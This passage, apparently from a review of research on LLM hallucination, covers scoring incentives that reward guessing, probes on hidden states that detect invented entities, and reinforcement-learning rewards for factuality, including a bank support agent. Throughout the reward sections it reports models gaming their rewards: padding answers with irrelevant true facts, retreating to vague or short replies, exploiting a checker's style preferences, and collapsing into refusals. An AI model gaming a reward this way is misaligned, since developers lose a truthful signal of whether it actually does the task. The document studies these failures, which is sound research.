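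For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler estimate. The share of false answers should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about Einstein's birthday because it appears many times in the training text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of past observations that occurred only once.

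The result applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be badly calibrated, so δ would be large and the bound would still hold.

The guessed nationality in the cyclist Kian Emadi's biography is a similar error, but removing "british" from the training text fixes it, since that system should report only what the table contains. Cleaning can't supply a birthday that the training text never mentions. Adding facts late in training can also increase hallucination. Bang and colleagues cite evidence that this happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts new to it, perhaps because the model learns to state things it has no basis for.

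Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A bonus of 1 for each accepted entity and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each flagged one create the same trade-off.

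A later experiment shows how scoring models by accuracy rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system abstained. With this check, all four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who chose systems by accuracy would leave it out. The experiment does not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive.

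### Whether one definition can cover both settings

Researchers disagree about whether contradicting an input table and misremembering a fact are the same kind of error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues think they are, and define a hallucination as a claim that is false in a stated reference world, which could be a table, a document or a dated copy of Wikipedia. The evaluator must also state which parts of that world the model can see and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations.

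By this definition, the claim that Dahlquist played in Silkworm is unknown if the evaluator treats his table as incomplete, and false if the evaluator treats it as complete. The proposal makes that choice explicit but does not provide a complete reference for open questions, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues acknowledge that none exists.

Bang and colleagues judge whether an answer is a hallucination by comparing it with the model's training data and input, and they object to using truth as the standard. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and someone asks it in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. "Tokyo" is out of date, but it agrees with what the model learned, so Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination. Outsiders can rarely apply this test because they can't search the training data of most commercial models.

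In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that a model states confidently. Only 35% of the 91 papers they audited use the word that way. They call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording of the question produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does, in which case the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible to the model.

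This distinction affects which remedies work. In tests on two fairly small models, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but less than 4% of the confabulations. When the prompts allowed "I don't know", most confabulations turned into admissions of uncertainty, and the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. Uncertainty signals from inside the model detected confabulations best, because a confident answer shows no doubt in its wording.

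### Detecting invented entities from word probabilities

The probability that a model gives each word is the easiest signal to obtain, since it requires no search. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested five scores of this kind on HalluEntity, their collection of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which contains 18,785 labelled entities, 15% of them hallucinated. "Entity" here means any meaningful unit, including phrases such as "strategic thinking". In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", only the place is labelled "hallucinated", because the date is correct.

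The usual measure for such detectors is AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two hallucinated entities score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucinated entity scores higher in five of the six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct entity, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

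The table shows results with Llama 3 8B supplying the probabilities. Precision and recall are for the threshold with the best F1.

| Score | What raises it | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | An improbable word | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | Probability spread over many possible words | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | Likely alternatives that contradict the chosen word | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
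| SAR | An improbable word that matters to the sentence's meaning | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | An uncertain keyword, or uncertainty in the earlier words it depends on | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

CCP has a precision of 15% and a recall of 100%, which is no better than flagging every entity. The simpler scores have the same weakness because an improbable word can still be correct. For example, the correct town after "born in" may be hard to predict. Focus does better by using context, but more than 60% of its flags are still wrong.

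ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but other models supplied the probabilities, so the test measures how unlikely the text is under a different model. Probabilities from the model that wrote the text might work better. Errors were also more common towards the end of a sentence, rising from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six.

### Labelling entities by web search

A detector can instead learn from labelled examples. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected these from answers to more than 20,000 prompts about general topics, famous people, scientific references and court cases. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages invention, so these answers probably contain more invented entities than ordinary answers do.

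Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so they treated a failed search the same as evidence that the entity is wrong. Liu, Gangal and colleagues would call the claim unknown when the search fails.

Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. A person independently searched for 50 of the entities and agreed with 84% of their labels. The researchers also paraphrased 100 Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. The labelling system found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

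If 15% of entities are wrong, as in HalluEntity, these rates imply that only 47% of the flags are correct:

(0.15 × 0.806) / (0.15 × 0.806 + 0.85 × 0.158) = 0.47

Facts from Wikipedia are also easy to find, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for obscure subjects. The labels are good enough to train a detector on thousands of examples, but a developer should not delete an entity because of a single label.

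### A probe on the model's hidden states

As a language model writes, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to estimate from this list whether the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. If hᵢ is the hidden state of token i, the probability is

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

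The probe multiplies each number in hᵢ by a learned weight from w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the sum into a probability. It takes hᵢ from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

Training begins by scoring every token against its label and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity, which allows for entities that are only partly wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are false. The probe adds almost no computing time because the model produces the hidden states anyway.

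A second version adds adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the model's layers, which improve detection but can also change what the model writes. An extra training term that penalises such changes nearly eliminated them for Llama 3.1 8B, while AUC stayed at 0.89.

The main results are for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, one of the methods in the table, samples several answers from the model, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

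| Detector | AUC on general prompts | AUC on medical prompts | Recall at a 10% false-alarm rate, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 72% |

The probes did equally well on medical questions, which were not in their training data. Probes trained on one model also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probes therefore can't be detecting only the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote the text.

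All these figures measure agreement with the search-based labels. Random labeling errors would make the probes look worse than they are, but systematic errors could make them look better. For example, if the labels wrongly mark real but obscure names as invented, a probe that learned to flag such names would be scored as correct. The probes are also unreliable when every entity is real and only the relation between them is wrong, because no single entity is incorrect.

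### Stopping when the probe gives a high score

Obeso and colleagues tested the probe as a hard rejection on SimpleQA. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped writing and answered "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold raised accuracy on the questions the system still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider that impractical.

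This rule would wrongly stop long answers far more often, because each additional correct entity could trigger a false alarm. If the errors are independent, even a 1% false-alarm rate per entity would stop 45% of answers with 60 correct entities, and a 10% rate would stop nearly all of them. A system that writes long text therefore needs to act on only the flagged entity.

### Correcting or retracting a single claim

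Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to repair flagged claims while the rest of the answer stays in place. Their system works in four steps:

1. One probe finds the entities in the text, and a second estimates whether each is hallucinated.
2. If the second probe's score is high enough, the model reconsiders the entity in a separate prompt. It can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it, and it writes a short passage to match.
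3. During training, further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has resolved the problem. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.
4. In use, the model writes several candidate passages and the system inserts the best one into the answer.

A correction that is probably right gets a higher reward than a doubtful one. The reward probes run on hidden states from a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the trained model to learn to evade them.

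Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search judged the results. With 32 candidates for each repair, hallucinations fell by 58%:

| Stage | Hallucinations left for every 100 by the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model | 100 |
| Trained model, no repairs | 90 |
| With repairs inserted, counting only their effect on later text | 55 |
| Also counting the claims that the repairs resolve | 42 |

Most of the improvement came from the model making fewer false claims after a correction or retraction appeared in its answer. Much of this needs no reinforcement learning, since inserting repairs written by the original model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

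The repairs were less reliable. The probes' flags had a precision of 85% and a recall of 56%, so they missed 44 of every 100 hallucinations that the trained model produced. Of the 56 they caught, the model corrected about 12, properly retracted 20 and mishandled 24. Prasad and colleagues also report rare cases in which repeated repairs caused the rest of an answer to degenerate.

The trained model achieved its lower error rate without avoiding names. Without repairs, its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With repairs inserted, the average fell 7% to 59.1. The trained model scored about the same as the original on most standard tests but lost two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

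Gemini also supplied the labels for training the probes, so any systematic mistakes it makes would count as successes in the evaluation. The argument for the method is partly that it costs less. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that having Gemini check every repair by web search would have cost about $344,000.

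## Qwen3: an all-or-nothing factuality reward against graded ones

Reinforcement learning can reward or reject a whole answer instead of the repair of a single claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a 2026 conference paper first released in October 2025, applies a strict form of this to Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. An answer earns 1 point if a checker finds no errors in it and 0 otherwise. The paper compares this hard rejection with a graded reward that deducts only part of an answer's score for each unsupported claim.

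### What a model learns from a group of answers

Both rewards work through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in this experiment.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average to get the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

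With rᵢ as the reward of answer i, the formula is

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and six get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two good answers each get an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

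If each answer has a 5% chance of earning the point, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The table gives the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

| Chance that an answer passes | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | under 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 1% | under 1% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 19% |

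The problem can return late in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how easy prompts increasingly produce groups of answers that all pass, while the hardest prompts still produce groups that all fail. The average reward then stops rising, and a developer can wrongly conclude that the model has finished learning.

A graded reward usually avoids this because the answers in a group rarely get identical scores. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a question-answering model wrote groups of four answers and got a point only for an exact match, and it earned nothing beyond a small reward for correct formatting. Giving partial credit for overlapping words fixed the problem at once. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) keeps the 1-or-0 reward but replaces the advantage with 2r − 1, so every answer in a failed group gets −1. This makes all the failed answers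 less likely, but it doesn't distinguish the ones that came closest.

Rare successes cause a different problem. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the advantage of a correct answer as the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. One success among eight answers therefore gets √7, or 2.65, while each of seven successes gets 0.38. If all eight answers contain an error and the checker misses it in one, training strongly reinforces that flawed answer.

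### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

Long answers may seem a bad fit for an all-or-nothing reward. Before training, Qwen3-8B made about 30 claims in a typical biography, and only about 9 were correct. If the reward had required evidence for every claim, almost no biography would have earned it.

The actual rule is more lenient. For each training prompt, the researchers saved up to ten web pages in advance. A search program picks eight passages from these pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether anything in the answer contradicts them. Omissions don't count as errors, and neither do claims missing from the passages, even if they are false.

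The graded reward uses VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence for each. Suppose an answer says that the drummer Michael Dahlquist was born in Seattle, played in Silkworm and collected stamps, and the documents confirm the first two claims but do not mention stamps. VeriScore gives it 2/3, while the all-or-nothing reward gives it 1. If the answer also says that he died in 2004, which the documents contradict, the scores become 2/4 and 0.

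### Results on Qwen3-8B

Long-form hallucination in the next table is the average share of unsupported claims on two sets of prompts, and short-form hallucination is the share of wrong answers to brief questions. The AlpacaEval score is how often a GPT-4.1 judge picks the tested model's answers over a reference model's, adjusted for length. The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and coding.

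| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the two factuality rewards differ by only 3.1 points, and their rates are almost equal except on biographies (45.8% against 51.7%). They differ more in answer quality. The AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points with the graded reward and by less than one with the all-or-nothing reward. To limit this drop, the researchers stopped the graded run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number. More steps might have reduced its hallucinations further, but would probably have lowered quality too.

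With the all-or-nothing reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The number of incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to about 5.

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the all-or-nothing reward had a bigger lead on long-form hallucination (37.7% against 46.9%) and a smaller one on AlpacaEval (43.0 against 38.4).

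### How models exploit a graded reward

The graded recipe comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). They found that rewarding only the share of supported claims produced short answers, because getting one fact right is easier than getting fifty right. When they added a bonus for the number of supported facts, the model could earn it with correct facts that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

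Their final reward therefore has three parts. With T as the number of claims and F as the number supported, it is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

With this reward, precision rose by an average of 23.1 points on six test sets, the number of correct facts rose by 23%, and the judge rated the answers no less helpful than before. So a graded reward does not have to damage quality. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes its VeriScore reward in its ablations as the percentage of supported claims. If that reward lacked the other two terms, it was the version that Chen and colleagues had already found easy to exploit. The Qwen3 model trained on it showed similar faults, adding correct but irrelevant facts and replacing details with general statements that are hard to get wrong.

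The extra terms may not close the loophole completely. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with the three-part reward in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies. But they were about as common with the other training methods that produced long answers, so the figure does not show that this reward taught the model to add them. The run also used a tenth as many training steps as the original. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9.

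*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models that answer from supplied documents learn to exploit such a reward in another way, by copying their sources, and that the usual defences only shift the problem.

### Separating the three differences

The all-or-nothing reward differs from VeriScore in more than its scale. It looks for contradictions instead of support, and it judges the whole answer instead of separate claims. The researchers trained models with three further rewards that mix these features:

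| Reward | Scale | What it looks for | Unit | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | graded | support | claims | quality fell |
| VeriScore with a pass mark of 0.5 | 1 or 0 | support | claims | quality fell |
| Share of claims without a contradiction | graded | contradiction | claims | correct but less relevant statements |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | graded | contradiction | whole answer | the model exploited the checker's preference for certain styles |
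| All-or-nothing reward | 1 or 0 | contradiction | whole answer | quality barely changed |

The last two rewards provide the cleanest comparison, because the same model checks the whole answer in both and little changes except the scale. An answer that is already correct can still gain points by sounding more convincing if it is rated, but not if the reward is a single all-or-nothing point. The comparison is good evidence that the coarser scale helped.

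The second row shows that a coarse scale is not enough by itself. But that row is a weak test of hard rejection, because an answer can pass with half its claims unsupported. None of these rewards required every claim to be supported.

Such a rule would probably work badly. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore's verdicts were correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A single wrong rejection would take away the answer's whole reward. Looking only for contradictions avoids many of these errors, because a search that finds no evidence does not count against the answer.

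### Why weak regularisation produced short answers

"He was a drummer" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full point. A second term in the training objective discourages the model from retreating to such answers:

average reward − β × (KL divergence between the trained model and the original)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. With β at 0.001, the reward increased because the model wrote brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell, while with β at 0.003 its answers stayed informative. The good result therefore depends on a developer tuning β.

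*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a theoretical argument that the all-or-nothing reward makes flawed answers less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. The standard solution to the objective shows why:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

The all-or-nothing reward is 1 for every error-free answer, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. A graded reward can favour some correct answers over others, for instance because a search confirms them more easily.

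This result does not guarantee that answers keep their length. Suppose the original model writes long answers 90% of the time and 2% of them pass, while half of its short answers pass. Long passing answers then make up 1.8% of all its answers, and short passing answers make up 5%. If training removed every failing answer and changed nothing else, the share of short answers would rise from 10% to 74%. A higher β limits this shift but also leaves more errors.

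### "I don't know" earns the full point

The reward gives "I don't know" 1 point, the same as a correct answer. An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores only 0.9 on average, so the reward alone would favour abstaining whenever the model has any doubt. Again, only the KL term keeps the model answering.

The trade was favourable at the chosen setting. The table shows the results per 100 questions on PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correct answers and abstentions before training are calculated from the reported error rates and accuracy.

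| Test | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 71 | 20 | 8 |
| PopQA, after | 27 | 18 | 55 |
| GPQA, before | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| GPQA, after | 28 | 44 | 28 |

Qwen3 avoided about 18 wrong answers on PopQA and nearly 5 on GPQA for each correct answer it lost. Stopping Llama 3.3 whenever a probe gave a high score lost about half the correct answers. Qwen3 also retained the knowledge behind the answers it withheld. When the test required an answer to every question, its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training.

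Abstention probably explains much of the gap between the two rewards on short questions (27.6% against 42.3%). "I don't know" contains no supported claims, so it gets no credit under VeriScore.

Rewarding abstention can also go wrong. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce KnowRL, a method whose reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering earns more reward on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Every run that used the published learning rate, or skipped a preparatory stage of ordinary training, collapsed into refusals.

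### A rerun with little effect from either reward

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with both rewards as baselines for their own method. They measured the results with VeriScore on five sets of long-form prompts. The table gives precision, the average percentage of supported claims.

| Model | Before training | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
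|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

No change exceeds 2.5 points, whereas both rewards cut unsupported claims by more than 20 points in the original experiment. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's precision stayed at about 30% throughout. The model's score on VeriScore's combined measure of precision and recall also barely changed, from 65.6 before training to 65.2 with the graded reward and 65.8 with the all-or-nothing one.

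Both rewards raised the combined score of Llama 3.1 8B by more than six points, but only because its answers contained more supported claims. The share of unsupported claims did not fall.

Luo and colleagues used different prompts and a different checker from the original experiment, and they do not report β or the number of steps for these runs. The original result depended heavily on β, so theirs does not refute it. Their result does show that neither reward works reliably without careful tuning, but it provides no evidence that one is better than the other.

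### When every sentence needs support

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested the missing combination, an all-or-nothing reward that requires support. An answer earned 1 point only if no factual sentence was unsupported or contradicted. They also wrote a checklist for each question of the facts that a good answer should include, and used it to measure coverage. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

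| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | Wins in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% |
| All-or-nothing support | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 11% |
| The same, plus detail and relevance | 31% | 42% | 19.9 | 21% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 29% |
| Coverage only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 38% |

The all-or-nothing reward doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model wrote less and won only half as often in creative writing. In early runs with a second model, answers shrank within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

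The fall in coverage is less certain than it looks, because about 70% of it comes from one of the four test sets. Every trained model scored close to zero on that set, including the one trained only for coverage. The evidence is clearer for questions that came with a document, where coverage fell from 60% to 43% and the number of factual sentences fell from 9.5 to 4.6.

This fits the idea that checking for contradictions, as well as the 1-or-0 scale, protected Qwen3's answers in the original experiment. But the two studies also used different prompts and checkers, so comparing them cannot show whether the idea is correct.

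The reward that Wang and colleagues prefer is a soft penalty:

0.5 × (1 if every sentence has support, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

An answer with an unsupported sentence loses half a point instead of the whole reward. This also addresses the missing signal in GRPO. Eight answers that all contain an error can still differ in coverage, so they would get different rewards and the model could learn from the group. Wang and colleagues needed two language models to draft each checklist and a third to merge the drafts, but in data-to-text generation the input table can serve as the checklist.

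## A customer-support agent: graded penalties on top of factual precision

A customer-support agent that works from a company's own records has a limited body of evidence, much as a data-to-text system does. A statement counts as unsupported if neither the customer's records nor the company's rules back it up, so checking it doesn't require a web search. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent, which now answers live requests, in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They work at T-Tech, the AI research arm of T-Technology Group, which owns the Russian bank T-Bank.

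The agent handles questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn a bonus for inviting friends. Five of its tools look up the customer's applications and offers, and two search and read a knowledge base of 12 documents. It can then answer in text, ask a clarifying question, hand the conversation to a human operator, or send it back to general routing if the customer has changed the subject. A table-to-text system is given all its evidence at the start, but this agent has to fetch its own, and only what it fetched in that conversation counts as support for its answer.

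### Why operators' replies are poor references

The bank's logs contain thousands of replies by human operators, which are possible reference texts. Stoianov and colleagues used a program based on GPT-5.2 to split 2,760 of these replies into 8,680 factual claims and check each claim against the knowledge base and the recorded customer data. The program found full support for 74.8% of the claims, but 45.2% of the replies contained at least one unresolved claim.

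About half of the unsupported claims depended on customer data that the agent's tools did not return in full. Others stated general rules missing from the knowledge base, or procedures such as whether the bank can reconsider a decision. Most were probably true, since a manual review suggested that operators were wrong in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. These facts came from a source the system cannot access, as did the band Silkworm in Michael Dahlquist's biography.

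The 74.8% is probably too low. The researchers tuned the program to find gaps in support, even if that meant more false alarms, and on 100 examples its flags had a precision of 66% and a recall of 90%. If those rates hold for all the claims, about 18% lacked full support, rather than 25% (0.252 × 0.66 / 0.90).

Training an agent to copy such replies teaches it to guess. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with a learner that must reach a goal at one end of a corridor. The teacher can see which end and walks straight there. The learner sees only the nearby squares, so by copying the teacher it learns to step left or right with equal probability. It would do better to pick a direction and keep walking until it could see the end, but the teacher never demonstrates that. The guessed nationality in the cyclist Kian Emadi's biography arises in the same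 way.

### Rewriting the replies or filtering a teacher's answers

Stoianov and colleagues first tried to clean the references by having a language model rewrite each operator's reply using only the supported claims. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the rewritten replies. They also fine-tuned it on conversations in which GPT-5.5 played the agent, with and without a hard rejection that removed every conversation whose answer a judge had flagged.

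They compared the agents on 500 past conversations that the bank's old bot had failed to handle. A GPT-5.5 judge read every text answer and flagged unsupported statements, distorted evidence and broken response rules. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers with at least one flag. Intent match is the share of all outcomes, including handoffs, that address what the customer needs.

| Training data | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Requests answered in text |
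|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' replies without unsupported claims | 23.7% | 55.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5's conversations | 19.5% | 78.3% | 70.5% |
| The same, flagged answers removed | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |

The rewritten replies were grounded but often unhelpful, probably because the deleted claims included the ones that resolved the request. Deleting unsupported words from WikiBio's reference texts did similar damage.

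The filter lowered the hallucination rate partly by making the agent answer less. Per 100 requests, the agent gave five to six fewer flagged answers, but also about five fewer unflagged ones. The judge checks only text answers, so the filter could not remove examples where the agent exits the conversation. Exits therefore made up a larger share of the remaining examples, and the trained agent's exits rose from 15.2% to 22.9% of requests.

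### Precision, coverage and the two together

The researchers then used reinforcement learning with GRPO, the same algorithm as in the Qwen3 experiments. Their reward has two basic components, both scored by a language model. Precision, p, measures how well the evidence that the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer. Coverage, c, measures how fully the answer expresses the claims in the operator's reply, regardless of wording. The combined reward in the table is their F1, 2pc/(p + c).

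| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Requests answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims alone | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 with verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F1 with all the operator's claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |

Coverage alone does not penalize unsupported additions, and the agent trained on it hallucinated more than before training. Precision alone produced the fewest hallucinations but also the lowest intent match, because a short or evasive reply can avoid errors without resolving the request. F1 fell between the two on both measures. Removing the unverified claims from the checklist lowered hallucinations by 6.6 points and intent match by 4.3 points.

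Coverage-only rewards fail in other settings too. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a small Qwen model on medical questions with a checklist for each. Rewarding coverage alone made its answers almost four times as long, and a judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. With F1 as the reward, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 68.0% of the time. Their precision measure counts a sentence only if it is correct and necessary, so padding lowers the score.

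How a reward combines precision and coverage also matters. When Ryu and colleagues replaced F1 with a simple average, precision rose by 2.1 points and coverage fell by 6.3. An average lets high precision make up for low coverage. With precision at 0.9 and coverage at 0.1, for example, the average is 0.50, but F1 is 0.18.

A relevance term can replace a checklist. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for precision alone, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a relevance term raised that figure to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. For their main model, they gave no weight to the separate bonus for the number of supported facts.

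The T-Tech reward also includes some hard rejections to discourage evasion. An agent earns nothing if it hands over or ends the conversation without a valid reason, such as a customer asking for an operator. A reply with no factual claims can score at most 0.6 for precision. Stoianov and colleagues trained without the KL term that kept Qwen3 from retreating to brief answers under the all-or-nothing reward.

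### A core that puts precision first

F1 has a weakness when coverage is low. It then stays low whatever the precision, so the agent gains little by removing unsupported claims. The final reward replaces F1 with this core:

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Suppose the evidence supports 90% of an answer's claims, and the answer expresses half of the operator's verified claims. The answer's core score is then 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.585. The table compares the two formulas on this answer and four others.

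| Precision | Coverage | F1 | p(0.3 + 0.7c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.585 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.643 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.185 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.370 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |

The first two answers have the same F1, but the new core score is higher for the more precise one. At a coverage of 0.1, doubling precision barely changes F1 but doubles the core score. An accurate answer that shares nothing with the operator's reply scores zero on F1 and 0.3 on the core, which matters because an operator's reply is only one of several good answers.

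In the final version, coverage also depends on whether the answer addresses the customer's request, so an answer can't score high just by repeating the operator's facts. If the agent cannot answer the request, an honest refusal receives a coverage score of at least 0.5.

Agents trained with F1 had almost stopped searching the knowledge base, so the researchers added a small retrieval bonus of 0.2 × p × q, where q is the share of the relevant sections that the agent retrieved, and capped the total at 1. With the F1 core, the bonus lowered the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 26.7%, but it also lowered the share of requests answered from 81.2% to 70.0%. Doubling the bonus raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%. At that size, an agent that retrieved all the relevant sections and gave a fully precise answer reached the cap with a core score of only 0.6, so it had no reason to improve that score.

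### From a rulebook score to ten weighted checks

A statement can be supported by the data and still be wrong to send. For example, the agent's tools may return the inviter's bonus when the customer is the invited friend, and the bank's rules forbid disclosing that amount. An entity check would accept it because it is in the records.

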